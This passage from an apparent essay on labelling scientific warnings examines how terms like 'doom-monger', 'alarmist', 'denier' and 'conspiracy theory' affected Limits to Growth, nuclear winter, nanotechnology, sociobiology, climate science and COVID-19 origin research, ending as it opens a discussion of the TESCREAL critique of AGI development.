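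Researchers have since checked the scenarios against what happened. Graham Turner found in 2008, and again in 2012, that the standard run fitted the data best. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) found the closest match with two other scenarios, one with double the resources and one with very rapid technical progress. In both, welfare, food and industrial production stop growing within a decade or so, but only the scenario with double the resources ends in collapse.

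Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and adjusted the model. They varied 35 of its parameters to best match data from recent decades on eight measures. The overall error fell by 18%, although the fit for food and resources got slightly worse and the error for human welfare doubled. The adjusted model still projects a collapse between 2024 and 2030 from lack of resources.

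These results support the 1972 warning less than they appear to. Nebel and colleagues tuned their version of the model to past data, so its agreement with that data does not test it. They had to use carbon dioxide as a proxy for all pollution and fossil fuel consumption as a proxy for all resources, and they warn against relying on the date of the peak or on anything the model projects after it. Most importantly, as Herrington notes, the scenarios differ much more after 2020 than before. Decades of good agreement therefore could not show whether the world was heading for collapse or about to level off. The American Scientist article describes the book's message about endless growth as worth hearing, but calls the model "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument". The Sussex group had made a similar criticism 39 years earlier.

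### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in the journal Science on how a nuclear war would affect the climate. It became known as TTAPS, after their initials. They reasoned that burning cities would send sooty smoke into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and that the smoke would spread around the globe and block sunlight. They calculated that after a 5,000-megaton war, land temperatures would fall to about −20°C within a month or so and stay below normal for 300 days, and that countries that had taken no part in the war would freeze too.

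Many Americans had heard about nuclear winter before the paper appeared in *Science*. Sagan, an astronomer famous for his television series *Cosmos*, had described it almost eight weeks earlier in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. A public relations firm helped promote a conference on the subject. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account, quotes a publicist named Porter on how the American invasion of Grenada had been lucky for the promoters. The government restricted coverage of the fighting, so reporters came home needing another story.

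Sagan later argued in Foreign Affairs that the nuclear powers should cut their arsenals, then tens of thousands of warheads, below the number that could cause a nuclear winter, which he put somewhere between 500 and 2,000. The politics of the nuclear winter paper had raised fears of losing money even before the attacks on it. Three of Sagan's co-authors worked at a NASA research centre in California, whose director was terrified of antagonising the Reagan administration, according to a biography quoted in Smithsonian Magazine. He dropped his objections to the work after Sagan intervened.

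The attacks soon followed. Some scientists, officials and policy advisers thought that Sagan in particular was using the climate to further an anti-nuclear agenda, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a study from a Johns Hopkins laboratory that does a lot of defence research. An opponent's blog, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), quotes the head of a Harvard research centre calling the manuscript "a political document rather than a scientific document". It also reports that the president of the Council for a Livable World, which campaigns for arms control, complained about the misrepresentation of science to the public. The blog gives these remarks without their context, but the second suggests that supporters of nuclear weapons were not the only critics. Officials in Washington also cited the CIA's assessment that Moscow was using the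 theory for its own political purposes.

The charge that nuclear winter research was political had some basis, since the papers often ended with advice on arms policy. But people who opposed disarmament also used the theory. President Reagan cited it to support his planned missile defences, and the Defense Department told Congress in 1985 that the theory strengthened the case for existing policy because it gave one more reason to deter war.

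At first the label did the field very little harm. Congress held hearings, invited Sagan and his opponents to testify, and ordered the Pentagon to review the science, then to repeat the review. The Defense Nuclear Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation funded research. Over eight years, more than 25 researchers in four countries produced 11 full studies.

Much of this research dealt with real faults in the TTAPS calculation. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans to keep the land warm, and it handled the removal of smoke by rain crudely. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, used a three-dimensional model that included winds and the oceans' warmth. In 1986 they wrote in Foreign Affairs that the cooling would be milder and shorter, more like autumn than winter,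 and that the apocalyptic conclusions had become very improbable. They still expected damage to harvests far from the war. The phrase "nuclear autumn" caught on, and critics used it to dismiss the theory, but this revision, the most damaging one, came from scientists who had been modelling nuclear winter since 1984.

Scouras and colleagues counted the main scientific studies and a selection of policy papers. The number peaked soon after 1983, fell to one or two a year by 1987, and reached zero in 1994. They attribute the decline mainly to the end of the Cold War. That would explain the lack of papers in the 1990s, but not the drop by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The 1986 revision and the ordinary loss of interest after researchers had run the obvious simulations are better candidates for the early drop. Scouras and colleagues give the political label a smaller role.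 In their account, it gave some officials a ready excuse to ignore conclusions they already found inconvenient because nobody could agree on what to do about them.

None of the nuclear winter authors lost their careers over the work. Turco won a MacArthur fellowship in 1986, and Toon was still publishing on the subject decades later. The National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting Sagan in 1992, but nuclear winter was at most part of the reason, since his colleagues had long grumbled about his fame. Two years later the Academy gave him a medal for his public work.

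Research resumed in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and others used modern climate models to study a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. They found average global cooling of 1.25°C that lasted for years, and 10% less rain and snow. For a war on the scale that TTAPS had imagined, the same group found a global drop of 7 to 8°C, more than the cooling of the last ice age, and a different model gave consistent results in 2019. These results seem closer to a "nuclear winter" than a "nuclear autumn". But they depend on how much soot the fires produce and how high it rises. In 2018, a group at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, concluded that the India–Pakistan war would hardly affect the climate. In 2020, scientists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found climate changes that did not last as long as an earlier study had suggested.

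Congress asked the National Academies to study the environmental effects of nuclear war. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found major uncertainties and missing data at every step from the explosions to their effects on society. The committee asked government agencies to support projects in which different groups run their models on the same problem and compare the results. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that committee members also wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. Ross (2025) says in the subtitle of *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists are divided. More than forty years after the TTAPS paper, nobody has refuted its central idea or settled its numbers.

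The field's later funders include a Swiss government task force on disarmament, Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and Open Philanthropy, the EA-linked funder of AI safety research. A critic who suspects the field of serving disarmament can point to these funders, but such groups became prominent funders only after government interest had faded.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler, then at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. He described "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things by placing other molecules exactly where they should react. Some assemblers could build copies of themselves. Drexler wrote that they would make almost anything cheaply and without pollution, and would help people to live very long lives and settle the solar system. They might also escape control and consume living things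 as raw material, a danger he called "grey goo". He thought somebody would eventually build assemblers, and wanted society to prepare.

His most prominent opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Smalley had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and said it started his own journey in nanotechnology. By 2001 he was arguing in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. He said a machine that handled atoms one at a time would need fingers made of atoms, which would be too fat to fit into the space and would stick to the atoms they handled.

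The two men debated this in four letters in Chemical & Engineering News, the American Chemical Society's magazine, under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler began by saying that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, work without fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that steel and silicon can't be made that way. Drexler answered that he had meant something more like a factory, with tiny conveyors and computer-controlled positioning arms, and no water. Smalley said that pushing molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that guiding it would take something very like an enzyme, which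 would again require water.

A reader could follow that technical dispute without knowing anything about either man. In his last letter, Smalley turned to a talk he had recently given to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston, who had written essays on nanotechnology beforehand. Nearly half of the 30 essays he read assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of those children were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to join him in showing children that the monster was not real.

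In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote a widely read essay in Wired about the dangers of self-replicating technology, and in 2002 Michael Crichton made a swarm of tiny robots the villain of a bestselling novel. Baum reports that Smalley, a leading advocate of the federal research programme, thought such talk threatened public support for the whole field. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says Smalley attacked assemblers because he feared for government funding. That motive does not make his chemistry wrong, but it helps explain why he argued that assemblers were impossible, since children and Congress might still have worried about them if he had only said they were a long way off.

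Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, study the exchange as boundary-work, a dispute over whose research counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for it, with consequences for funding and legislation. They give much of the responsibility to magazines like the one that printed the letters, which they call "para-scientific media" because such magazines explain science to a broader audience than journals do. The magazines' editors presented several connected uncertainties as a contest between two men with opposite views. Neither man represented readers who thought that some assemblers might work, in some materials, after a long time.

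Drexler popularised "nanotechnology" in the 1980s as a name for assemblers, but chemists and materials scientists used it for new coatings, powders and carbon tubes. By 2003 he was calling his own subject "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion. The New Atlantis found it ironic that an industry lobbyist in Washington dismissed Drexler's "fantasies" when lawmakers who voted to support the field had something like them in mind.

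Congress approved a law in November 2003 authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An earlier House version had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final version replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", a branch of ordinary chemistry in which molecules arrange themselves. The law therefore left out Drexler's programme but funded the field he had named. Smalley's letter about the children appeared in print on 1 December, after both houses had voted. If criticism influenced the lawmakers, it was his earlier argument that assemblers were impossible, or the lobbying, rather than the well-known phrase in that letter.

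The study that Congress had ordered came out in 2006, a year after Smalley died. The National Academies committee that wrote it suggested experiments, without endorsing Drexler or treating Smalley's objections as decisive. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler. In 2004 Drexler himself wrote with a colleague that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators, so grey goo would not come about by accident. He later worked on the risks of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

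### Label or criticism?

No label visibly stopped the research by itself in any of the three cases. West German politicians took up *Limits* the same year Nature called it a whiff of doomsday, and American agencies funded nuclear winter studies for years while opponents called the subject propaganda. Interest fell when something else changed, such as the economy or the quality of the climate models. The technical criticism also outlasted the labels. Few people now remember Maddox's book, but anyone who uses World3 still has to answer the Sussex group's criticisms.

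Nanotechnology is the best candidate for an exception, because Drexler's programme lost its place in federal policy and never regained it. But the label's effect is harder to separate from that of the scientific criticism here than in the other cases. Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, accused Drexler of frightening children just after telling him that his chemistry would not work. A congressional aide who deferred to Smalley could have done so because of either the accusation or the technical criticism.

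The labels seem to have affected legitimacy more than credibility. People who disliked the policies that came with a warning could use the label as a reason to look no further than the uncertainties and do nothing. Those uncertainties were real, though, and technical critics had usually found them first. If scientists could have tested nuclear winter in a laboratory, Sagan's politics would have mattered much less. Labels should likewise matter less for an AI safety experiment like the insecure-code study, which others have repeated, than for a forecast about machines that do not exist yet, which is more like World3.

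In 1973, the same Sussex essays appeared under a neutral title in Britain and with "doom" on the cover in the United States. If a researcher had then asked readers in both countries how far they trusted the MIT team, the comparison might have shown whether the label affected the team's credibility, although the two countries differed in many other ways.

### The warnings nobody remembers

A larger problem with these cases is survivorship bias. People still write about *Limits*, nuclear winter and assemblers because the ideas survived the attacks on them. A warning that a label destroyed would have left a paper or two and no later literature, so a historian would be unlikely to find it. Suppose critics called 100 warnings alarmist in the 1970s, and 90 of them lost their funding as a result and disappeared. Someone writing in 2026 would find the other ten, each with decades of follow-up studies,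 and conclude that labels do little harm.

The survivors also had unusual advantages. *Limits* came out of MIT and became a bestseller, Carl Sagan, the most famous astronomer in America, promoted the nuclear winter research, and Drexler had a popular book and his own institute. A junior researcher without such advantages might have given up after one hostile review. Others may have seen what happened to Sagan and never started similar work, so they would not appear in any count of publications.

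Collections of cases can mislead in the other direction too. Seefried cites a chapter on *Limits* in a German book about the history of false ecological alarms. Labelled warnings will usually look wrong in such a book because its editors selected false alarms, and a collection of warnings that came true would give the opposite impression. It is also hard to sort warnings into true and false, since a good warning can prevent what it predicts, which is partly why Seefried declines to judge the accuracy of *Limits*. For example, programmers spent years repairing the dates in old software before 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided that the millennium bug had been a panic.

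A fairer study would start from the warnings rather than the controversies. A historian could list every paper in Nature and Science between 1970 and 1990 that predicted large-scale harm, record which ones critics labelled and how good the technical objections were, and follow the authors' grants and jobs for ten years. The study would need the unlabelled warnings for comparison, because most lines of research eventually lose their funding.

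## Historical cases: labels that tied research to a political side

Labels such as "racist", "Marxist" and "denier" place a person on a political side, which gives listeners a reason unrelated to the evidence to believe or disbelieve that person. "Doom-monger", by contrast, is mainly a complaint about gloom. People used political labels in the disputes over sociobiology, climate change and the origin of COVID-19. In the COVID-19 dispute, scientists themselves used such a label, and it ended up hurting them.

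### Sociobiology and its later names

Edward O. Wilson, a Harvard entomologist, published *Sociobiology: The New Synthesis* in 1975. Biologists had recently worked out how natural selection can favour self-sacrifice. A bird that gives an alarm call may die, but if the call saves enough relatives that share its genes, the habit of calling can spread. Wilson combined such theories with field studies of animal societies. Only the first and last of the book's 27 chapters focused on people. In the last, he suggested that genes might partly explain human aggression, sex roles, morality and religion.

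In November, sixteen scientists, teachers, doctors and students from the Boston area answered Wilson with an open letter, *Against “Sociobiology”* (Allen, Beckwith and colleagues, 1975). The signers included Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, two prominent evolutionary biologists at Harvard. They called Wilson the latest in a long line of "biological determinists". They wrote that earlier theories of this kind had provided a basis for American sterilisation laws and for the eugenics policies that led to gas chambers in Nazi Germany.

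The letter also contained scientific objections. Nobody had found the genes for conformity or spite that Wilson wrote about. Societies can change within a few generations, much faster than genes can spread. Wilson explained this with a "multiplier effect", through which small genetic changes have large social results, but the signers found no basis for it in his book. They also thought describing ants with words like "slavery" and "caste" made human institutions look natural. But they did not deny that genes influence human behaviour, so the scientific disagreement was about how much and in which respects.

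Wilson replied in The New York Review of Books in December. He called the letter "an openly partisan attack" and complained that he had not known of it until three days before it came out, although two of the signers worked in his building. He quoted an article in which he had warned that a genetic tendency toward a behaviour, such as war, cannot justify it. A few months later, Wilson (1976) wrote in *Academic Vigilantism and the Political Significance of Sociobiology* that the critics labelled a scientist and associated him with past deeds that decent people find repellent. In his view, the scientist then had to defend himself, which made his ideas easier to discredit. Wilson also wrote that it had become difficult to hold an open forum on sociobiology anywhere around Boston.

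The label became harsher as it spread. One of the professors told a student newspaper that sociobiology was not a racist doctrine, though it could feed racist ones. Students in a committee against racism still cited the professors as their authority for leaflets that called the book "dangerously racist". The committee repeated the charge in *Sociobiology*, a 1977 article in The Harvard Crimson, but conceded that Wilson said nothing explicit about race. At a scientific meeting in Washington in 1978, activists accused Wilson of genocide and poured a pitcher of iced water over him.

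Wilson labelled his critics too, calling them "tabula rasa Marxists", meaning that their politics led them to see the mind as a blank slate. His friend Bernard Davis accused Gould of "Neo-Lysenkoism", after Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose politically favoured theories did great damage to Soviet genetics. Lewontin did draw on Marxist thought, so Wilson's label had some basis, but using it did not address the complaint about the missing genes. Wilson also attacked the group's standing by pointing out that the 35 people who signed a later article included eight professors, and that the others included students and research assistants.

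The sociologist Ullica Segerstråle interviewed people on both sides. In *Politics by Scientific Means and Science by Political Means* (2000), she argues that much of the quarrel was about what counts as good science. Many critics came from laboratories, where a gene was something a researcher could identify. Wilson and other modellers thought it normal to assume a gene existed, derive predictions from that assumption and leave the details for later. Each side thought its own method was obviously sound, so it readily attributed the other side's mistakes to ideology.

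Segerstråle also suggests that the critics may have used politics to get their scientific arguments heard. Gould and Lewontin believed that biologists were too quick to assume that natural selection had shaped every trait for a purpose, an unpopular view in the 1970s. "We opened up the debate by taking a strong position," Gould told a meeting in 1984, explaining that scientists keep quiet until somebody makes it legitimate to disagree. Segerstråle doubts that anyone planned this from the start, and thinks both men's outrage was real. Still, if Gould was right, the political label brought attention to the technical criticism, and a historian can't fully separate the effects of the two.

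The people who changed their minds because of the label seem to have been academics in other fields. Segerstråle writes that many people accepted the critics' view of the book and very few read it. The biologist George Barlow recalled visiting universities where former colleagues who did not study behaviour reacted to the word "sociobiology" as if to a curse. They knew that it had something to do with animals and was bad, perhaps sexist or racist, but could explain nothing about how it worked. In 1980 the critics quoted in The Harvard Crimson a defender named Tooby, who conceded that their charges had "gained wide currency". (He was probably John Tooby, who later helped to found evolutionary psychology.)

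Specialists reacted differently. In 1989 the Animal Behavior Society rated *Sociobiology* the most important book ever written on animal behaviour, ahead of one by Darwin. This fits the theory of source cues, which predicts that a label matters least to the people best able to judge the contents. But they had other reasons to like the book, and many regarded the chapters on humans as a distraction.

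The research mostly survived under other names. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sociobiology*, most scientists who studied animals in this way switched to other terms during the controversy, usually "behavioural ecology". A typical example is research on the jewel wasp, which Wilson would have called sociobiology and which hardly anyone objects to on political grounds. The first female to lay eggs in a blowfly pupa lays about 91% daughters, because a few sons are enough to mate with all their sisters. A later female lays more sons than daughters, since her sons can also mate with the first wasp's daughters. A mathematical model based on this reasoning predicts the proportions fairly well.

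*Evolutionary psychology as public science* (Cassidy, 2006) reports that some British researchers described the term "behavioural ecology" as a tactic for avoiding the notoriety of "sociobiology". Others insisted that the two really differed, and Britain did have its own tradition of such research before Wilson's book *Sociobiology*.

Researchers who studied humans took longer to settle on a name. Larregue, Lavau and Khelfaoui (2021) trace the change in *La sociobiologie est morte, vive la psychologie évolutionniste !* ("Sociobiology is dead, long live evolutionary psychology!"). When researchers founded a society for the subject in 1988, they deliberately left "sociobiology" out of its name, despite Wilson's protests. In 1996 the society's members voted to rename their journal, *Ethology and Sociobiology*, as *Evolution and Human Behavior*. The psychologist David Buss listed "sociobiology"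 among the keywords of a well-known article in 1989, but in 1995 he wrote a section headed "Why I Am Not a Sociobiologist". Larregue and colleagues see these changes as an effort to avoid courtesy stigma, or discredit by association.

Stigma probably does not explain every change of name. The journal's new editors gave other reasons for the new title, including its focus on humans and its openness to different theories. The anthropologist Jerome Barkow listed six names he had used for his own work between 1973 and 1994. He had already changed the label once before Wilson's book came out, and he was using "sociobiology" in 1989, when the word supposedly carried a stigma. Evolutionary psychologists also had some new ideas. They described the mind as a collection of specialised mechanisms that evolved to solve our ancestors' problems, whereas sociobiologists had mostly studied behaviour. Even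 so, the psychologist Irwin Silverman wrote in 2003 that the same people were studying the same things within the same theories as when they had called themselves sociobiologists.

The new name became widely used. Larregue and colleagues found 2,636 publications on evolutionary psychology between 1982 and 2018, most of them after 2000, and Cassidy found that the term had largely replaced "sociobiology" in the British press. But the opposition continued. In 2000 the sociologist Hilary Rose and the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who had both opposed sociobiology, edited a book of essays against evolutionary psychology, and critics continued to connect the field with eugenics and with research on race and intelligence. A radio producer told Cassidy that most of the media could not tell the names apart. The change also worried some people outside sociobiology. The journal's new title had dropped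 "ethology" as well, and Charlesworth (1998), in *A New, Disturbing Trend for Human Ethology*, took this as a sign that his own field was in trouble.

Wilson thought the stigma lasted about 25 years. He told the Academy of Achievement that the "malodor drifted away", and that books in favour of human sociobiology outnumbered those against by about 20 to one between 1975 and 1995. The ratio is weak evidence because he counted only books in his own library, but his general point is consistent with the growth in publications. The argument over motives has lasted longer. In December 2025, a writer in Quillette (2025) was still accusing the signers of the 1975 letter of wanting to police Wilson's work rather than weigh the evidence for it.

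Segerstråle credits the critics with one lasting benefit. When the leaders of the Human Genome Project announced in 2000 that they had nearly finished, they also called for laws against genetic discrimination. She thinks 25 years of argument about sociobiology had alerted them to the danger.

### Climate science and the 2009 emails

In the climate dispute, people who accept the mainstream science call their opponents "deniers", a word that brings Holocaust denial to mind. Many of the opponents prefer to be called "sceptics", which scientists also aspire to be, and they call climate scientists and campaigners "alarmists".

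In 2015, Candice Howarth and Amelia Sharman reviewed academic articles and a selection of online writing about labels in the climate debate, such as "denier" and "alarmist". *Deniers vs alarmists*, their article about the research in The Conversation, mentions politicians who rail against "flat-earth climate sceptics" and people who want to call anyone who says "denier" a "global warming Nazi". Their main complaint is that the labels cover only the extremes. In Energy Live News' *Climate change labels confuse the debate* (2015), Howarth observes that there is no label for people in the middle or for those who take no part. A listener who hears only about deniers and alarmists may conclude that everyone belongs to one of two camps.

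The labels plausibly contribute to polarisation, but a review of texts can't establish that they do. People who already dislike each other will invent names for each other, so the labels could be a result of polarisation as well as a cause, as Howarth and Sharman recognise. To find out whether a charge of alarmism lowers trust, researchers need to measure trust before and after the charge, and they had an unplanned opportunity to do so in 2009.

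In November 2009, somebody released private emails between climate scientists in England and the United States without their permission. Critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data, and called the affair "Climategate". Several investigations found nothing to support the accusation. But the emails looked like proof to people who already called the scientists alarmists. Senator James Inhofe, a Republican, wanted the Justice Department to open criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists.

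Surveys found that trust in scientists fell. Pielke's *Lost Trust* (2009) discusses a Washington Post poll from December 2009, in which trust in scientists was one of the two answers that had changed most since April. Trust had fallen across all political views, though by different amounts, while support for cutting greenhouse gases stayed strong. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and found significant declines in Americans' belief in climate change, their sense of its risks and their trust in scientists. According to a summary of the working paper with the same title, the people who lost trust because of the Climategate emails were mainly conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on global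 warming.

The British figures are similar. YouGov (2013) found that the share of people who called climate change an urgent problem requiring immediate action fell from 37% to 28% between 2009 and 2010, but otherwise barely changed over the series. By 2013 the British public trusted senior climate academics more than any other group in the survey to tell the truth about climate change.

It is hard to say how much of this the emails caused. Unemployment was rising sharply at the same time, and in the United States an argument over health care pushed climate change out of the news. Few people seem to have followed the story closely. In a June 2010 survey described in Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*, about a third of Americans remembered hearing or reading about Climategate, and 71% of those could not recall any details, which leaves only about one American in ten who could. People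 can forget the details of a scandal and keep the bad impression, which is how a source cue would work. But if most people had missed the story altogether, the recession and the change in news coverage probably caused much of the damage to public opinion.

The emails may have had a clearer effect on American television weather presenters. Maibach (2011) reports that the emails undermined the presenters' belief in global warming and possibly their trust in climate scientists. Most American adults watch local television news, and most of the public considers weather presenters a trustworthy source on global warming.

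Public belief in global warming recovered within about three years. In a December 2012 poll, 78% of Americans said that temperatures were rising. Legal Planet's *Attitudes toward climate change and environmental science* (2012) points out that opinion had changed most among the roughly 30% who had little or no trust in what scientists say about the environment. These people were presumably responding to the weather, or to somebody other than scientists. Belief in a finding can therefore recover among people who still do not trust the researchers, so a poll question about warming is a poor measure of whether scientists have regained their credibility.

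The label's effect on legitimacy has lasted longer, at least among Republican officials. In 2025 the Federal Judicial Center, which educates American judges, included a chapter on climate science in its guide to scientific evidence. According to *Credible climate planning*, the Republican attorneys general of 27 states asked the Center on 29 January 2026 to withdraw the chapter. They disagreed with its content and also objected that its authors were advocates of aggressive climate policy. The Center deleted the chapter eight days later.

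### Did climate scientists hold back?

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) looked at studies that compared climate scientists' forecasts with later observations. They concluded that the forecasts had tended to be too low, whereas the label "alarmist" implies that they were too high. The tendency was especially evident in the physical science reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Overestimates also occurred, but less often. Brysse and colleagues call the tendency "erring on the side of least drama", and their examples include predictions about Arctic ozone loss and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

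Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists understate dramatic findings mainly because they value restraint, dispassion and moderation, though people often cite this work as proof that critics frightened scientists into silence. A dramatic result makes scientists uneasy, so they demand more evidence for it than for a dull one, and they would do this even if nobody had ever called them alarmists. Forecasts can also be too low for purely technical reasons, for instance when nobody yet knows how to model the way an ice sheet breaks up.

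The label could still make the tendency worse, because it makes overestimates more damaging. An IPCC report wrongly stated that the Himalayan glaciers could melt by 2035, and the error made news around the world soon after the emails did. An estimate too low by a similar margin rarely becomes a scandal. A scientist who knows this has a reason to choose the lower of two defensible numbers.

Readers who lower an estimate because they expect alarmism would then correct in the wrong direction. If scientists' best estimate of sea level rise is 80 centimetres but they publish 60 to be safe, a reader who thinks they are alarmists and subtracts a quarter arrives at 45, just over half the best estimate.

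Not everyone accepts that climate science has been too timid. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* charges that over 40 years the field turned from a way of handling uncertainty into "a teleological campaign against doubt". This charge and Brysse and colleagues' findings can both be true, since a scientist can publish a number that is too low and express too much confidence in it. That combination is bad for credibility because critics will notice the confidence long before anyone can check the number.

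### The origin of COVID-19

In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in the medical journal The Lancet in support of their colleagues in China. They praised the Chinese scientists for sharing data quickly and condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They wrote that such theories created fear and prejudice and endangered the cooperation needed to fight the virus. They declared no competing interests.

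Some of the rumours the scientists had in mind were far-fetched, but the wording of their statement covered more than those. At least three claims were circulating: that someone had built the virus as a weapon, that researchers had altered it in ordinary experiments, and that an unaltered wild virus had infected somebody at a laboratory. The third is compatible with a natural origin in the sense that the virus would have evolved in animals. The scientists relied on analyses of the virus's genome, which were useful for assessing the first two claims because they could reveal signs of manipulation, but much less useful for determining whether a wild virus had reached people through a market or a laboratory. Many readers nonetheless took the statement to rule out all three.

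American politics made the distinction harder to keep. *Scientists ‘strongly condemn’ rumors and conspiracy theories about origin of coronavirus outbreak*, a news story reposted by ChemDiv, put the statement alongside remarks by the Republican senator Tom Cotton. He had told Fox News there was no evidence that the disease began at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a laboratory near the first known cases, but that people needed "to at least ask the question". A scientist who asked the same question now risked sounding like a conspiracy theorist and a supporter of Cotton.

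The statement began to backfire on its signers in 2021. Peter Daszak, a British zoologist who had organised and signed it, was president of the EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that had funded research at the Wuhan institute for years. Times Higher Education's *Under-fire Lancet admits conflict of interest on lab-leak letter* (2021) describes how The Lancet added a statement of competing interests in June and recused Daszak from its taskforce on the virus's origins. By then, several leading scientists were taking a possible laboratory leak seriously.

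In July about two dozen of the original signers wrote to The Lancet again. They still thought a natural origin much more likely, but they supported further investigation and did not repeat the phrase about conspiracy theories. The South China Morning Post reported that they called on everyone "to turn down the heat of the rhetoric". That September the journal published a reply from scientists on the other side, *An appeal for an objective, open, and transparent scientific debate*. They wrote that the 2020 statement had had "a silencing effect" on scientists and science journalists. They considered a laboratory accident plausible and, according to The Quint, saw no direct support for a natural origin.

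The evidence that the label silenced people is suggestive at best. The scientists who described the effect were among those it affected, and they had an interest in explaining why so few colleagues had publicly agreed with them. The South China Morning Post's *Jury still out on lab-leak Covid-19 origins, researchers say in Lancet letter* notes that The Lancet had previously published only letters in favour of a natural origin. That fits the scientists' account, but another possible explanation is that the editors had received few good letters on the other side. Many journalists had a separate reason to be wary of the laboratory theory, since President Trump and his allies were promoting it while blaming China for the pandemic.

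Over about a year and a half, editors, journalists and some scientists visibly changed their minds about what it was acceptable to discuss. It is harder to say whether the public came to trust the signers less. Hostile commentary, such as an UnHerd article (2021) accusing The Lancet of "shredding its reputation", is weak evidence because its writer may never have thought much of the journal. A survey of trust in the signers before and after Daszak's interests became known would have been better evidence. Experimenters have since tested whether the phrase "conspiracy theory" makes people believe a claim less.

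The origin of the virus remains unsettled. In June 2025, an expert group advising the World Health Organization concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to a spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not supplied the information the group had requested. American intelligence agencies disagree, most with low confidence, and in January 2025 the CIA joined those that favour a laboratory origin. So the signers may well have been right about the virus's origin. Their critics' strongest complaints are that they treated an open question as closed, insulted people who asked it, and did not disclose a relevant interest.

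### Why the labels worked differently

Sociobiologists could escape their label by renaming their field, because the stigma was attached to the name. A new name would not have helped climate scientists escape the label "alarmist," which refers to their conclusions and would apply as long as they kept reporting that the world was getting hotter. "Doomer" also refers to a conclusion, so although AI safety researchers can rename their field, as some already have, anyone who says in public that AI may cause human extinction will probably still be called a doomer.

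Renaming a field also hides a label's effects from later researchers. A historian who searched only for "sociobiology" would see the field fade within about 20 years of the letter, even though the same researchers were publishing more than before. Self-censorship is even harder to detect. Brysse and colleagues could look for it in climate science because later measurements of the ice and the atmosphere showed which forecasts had been too low, but nobody can check forecasts about AI and human extinction in the same way.

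Partisan sorting can also keep a label effective long after most people have forgotten the events behind it. By 2013, climate academics were again at the top of the British trust rankings, and most Americans had accepted for years that temperatures were rising. But the attorneys general who wrote to the Federal Judicial Center in 2026 could succeed without persuading the public if the Center decided that keeping the chapter was not worth a dispute.

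The scientists who signed the Lancet statement faced a backlash that those who signed the letter against Wilson largely avoided, and the reason is less obvious. Gould became president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 1999, and his books stayed popular. He and Lewontin had linked a colleague's work to Nazi gas chambers, a much worse accusation than believing in a conspiracy theory. But they were open about their politics, so readers could allow for that from the start, and they gave scientific arguments that people could keep debating after the insults had lost their force. The Lancet statement was short and relied heavily on the standing of its signers, so once readers learned what Daszak had not disclosed, little else in it could persuade them. AI researchers who dismiss their critics as deniers or conspiracy theorists run the same risk, especially if they hold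 shares in an AI company or depend on a funder their readers don't know about.

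## Critical texts: the TESCREAL argument and its replies

In April 2024 the online journal First Monday published *The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence*, by Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, and Émile Torres, a former longtermist. Gebru and Torres argue that so many companies want to build AGI because of seven connected ideologies. They mainly criticize the companies, but they also argue that many people who warn about AGI belong to the same movement and help the companies avoid blame.

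### The argument

The acronym lists the ideologies in roughly the order they appeared. Transhumanists want to use technology to make people smarter, healthier and longer-lived, until they are no longer quite human. Extropians, a libertarian group that organised in 1988, wanted intelligence and lifespans to expand without limit. Singularitarians expect AI to start improving itself and soon surpass humans. Cosmists hope that our descendants, some of them uploaded minds, will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism complete the list.

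Gebru and Torres begin with eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic guide to the paper, Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. In 1909, California began sterilising people it considered unfit, and Nazi Germany later used the state's program as a template. In the 1990s, advances in genetics made it seem possible that parents could one day improve their children within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres call the enthusiasm for this a second wave of eugenics. Its supporters deny any connection with the old prejudices, but Gebru and Torres doubt this, according to Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

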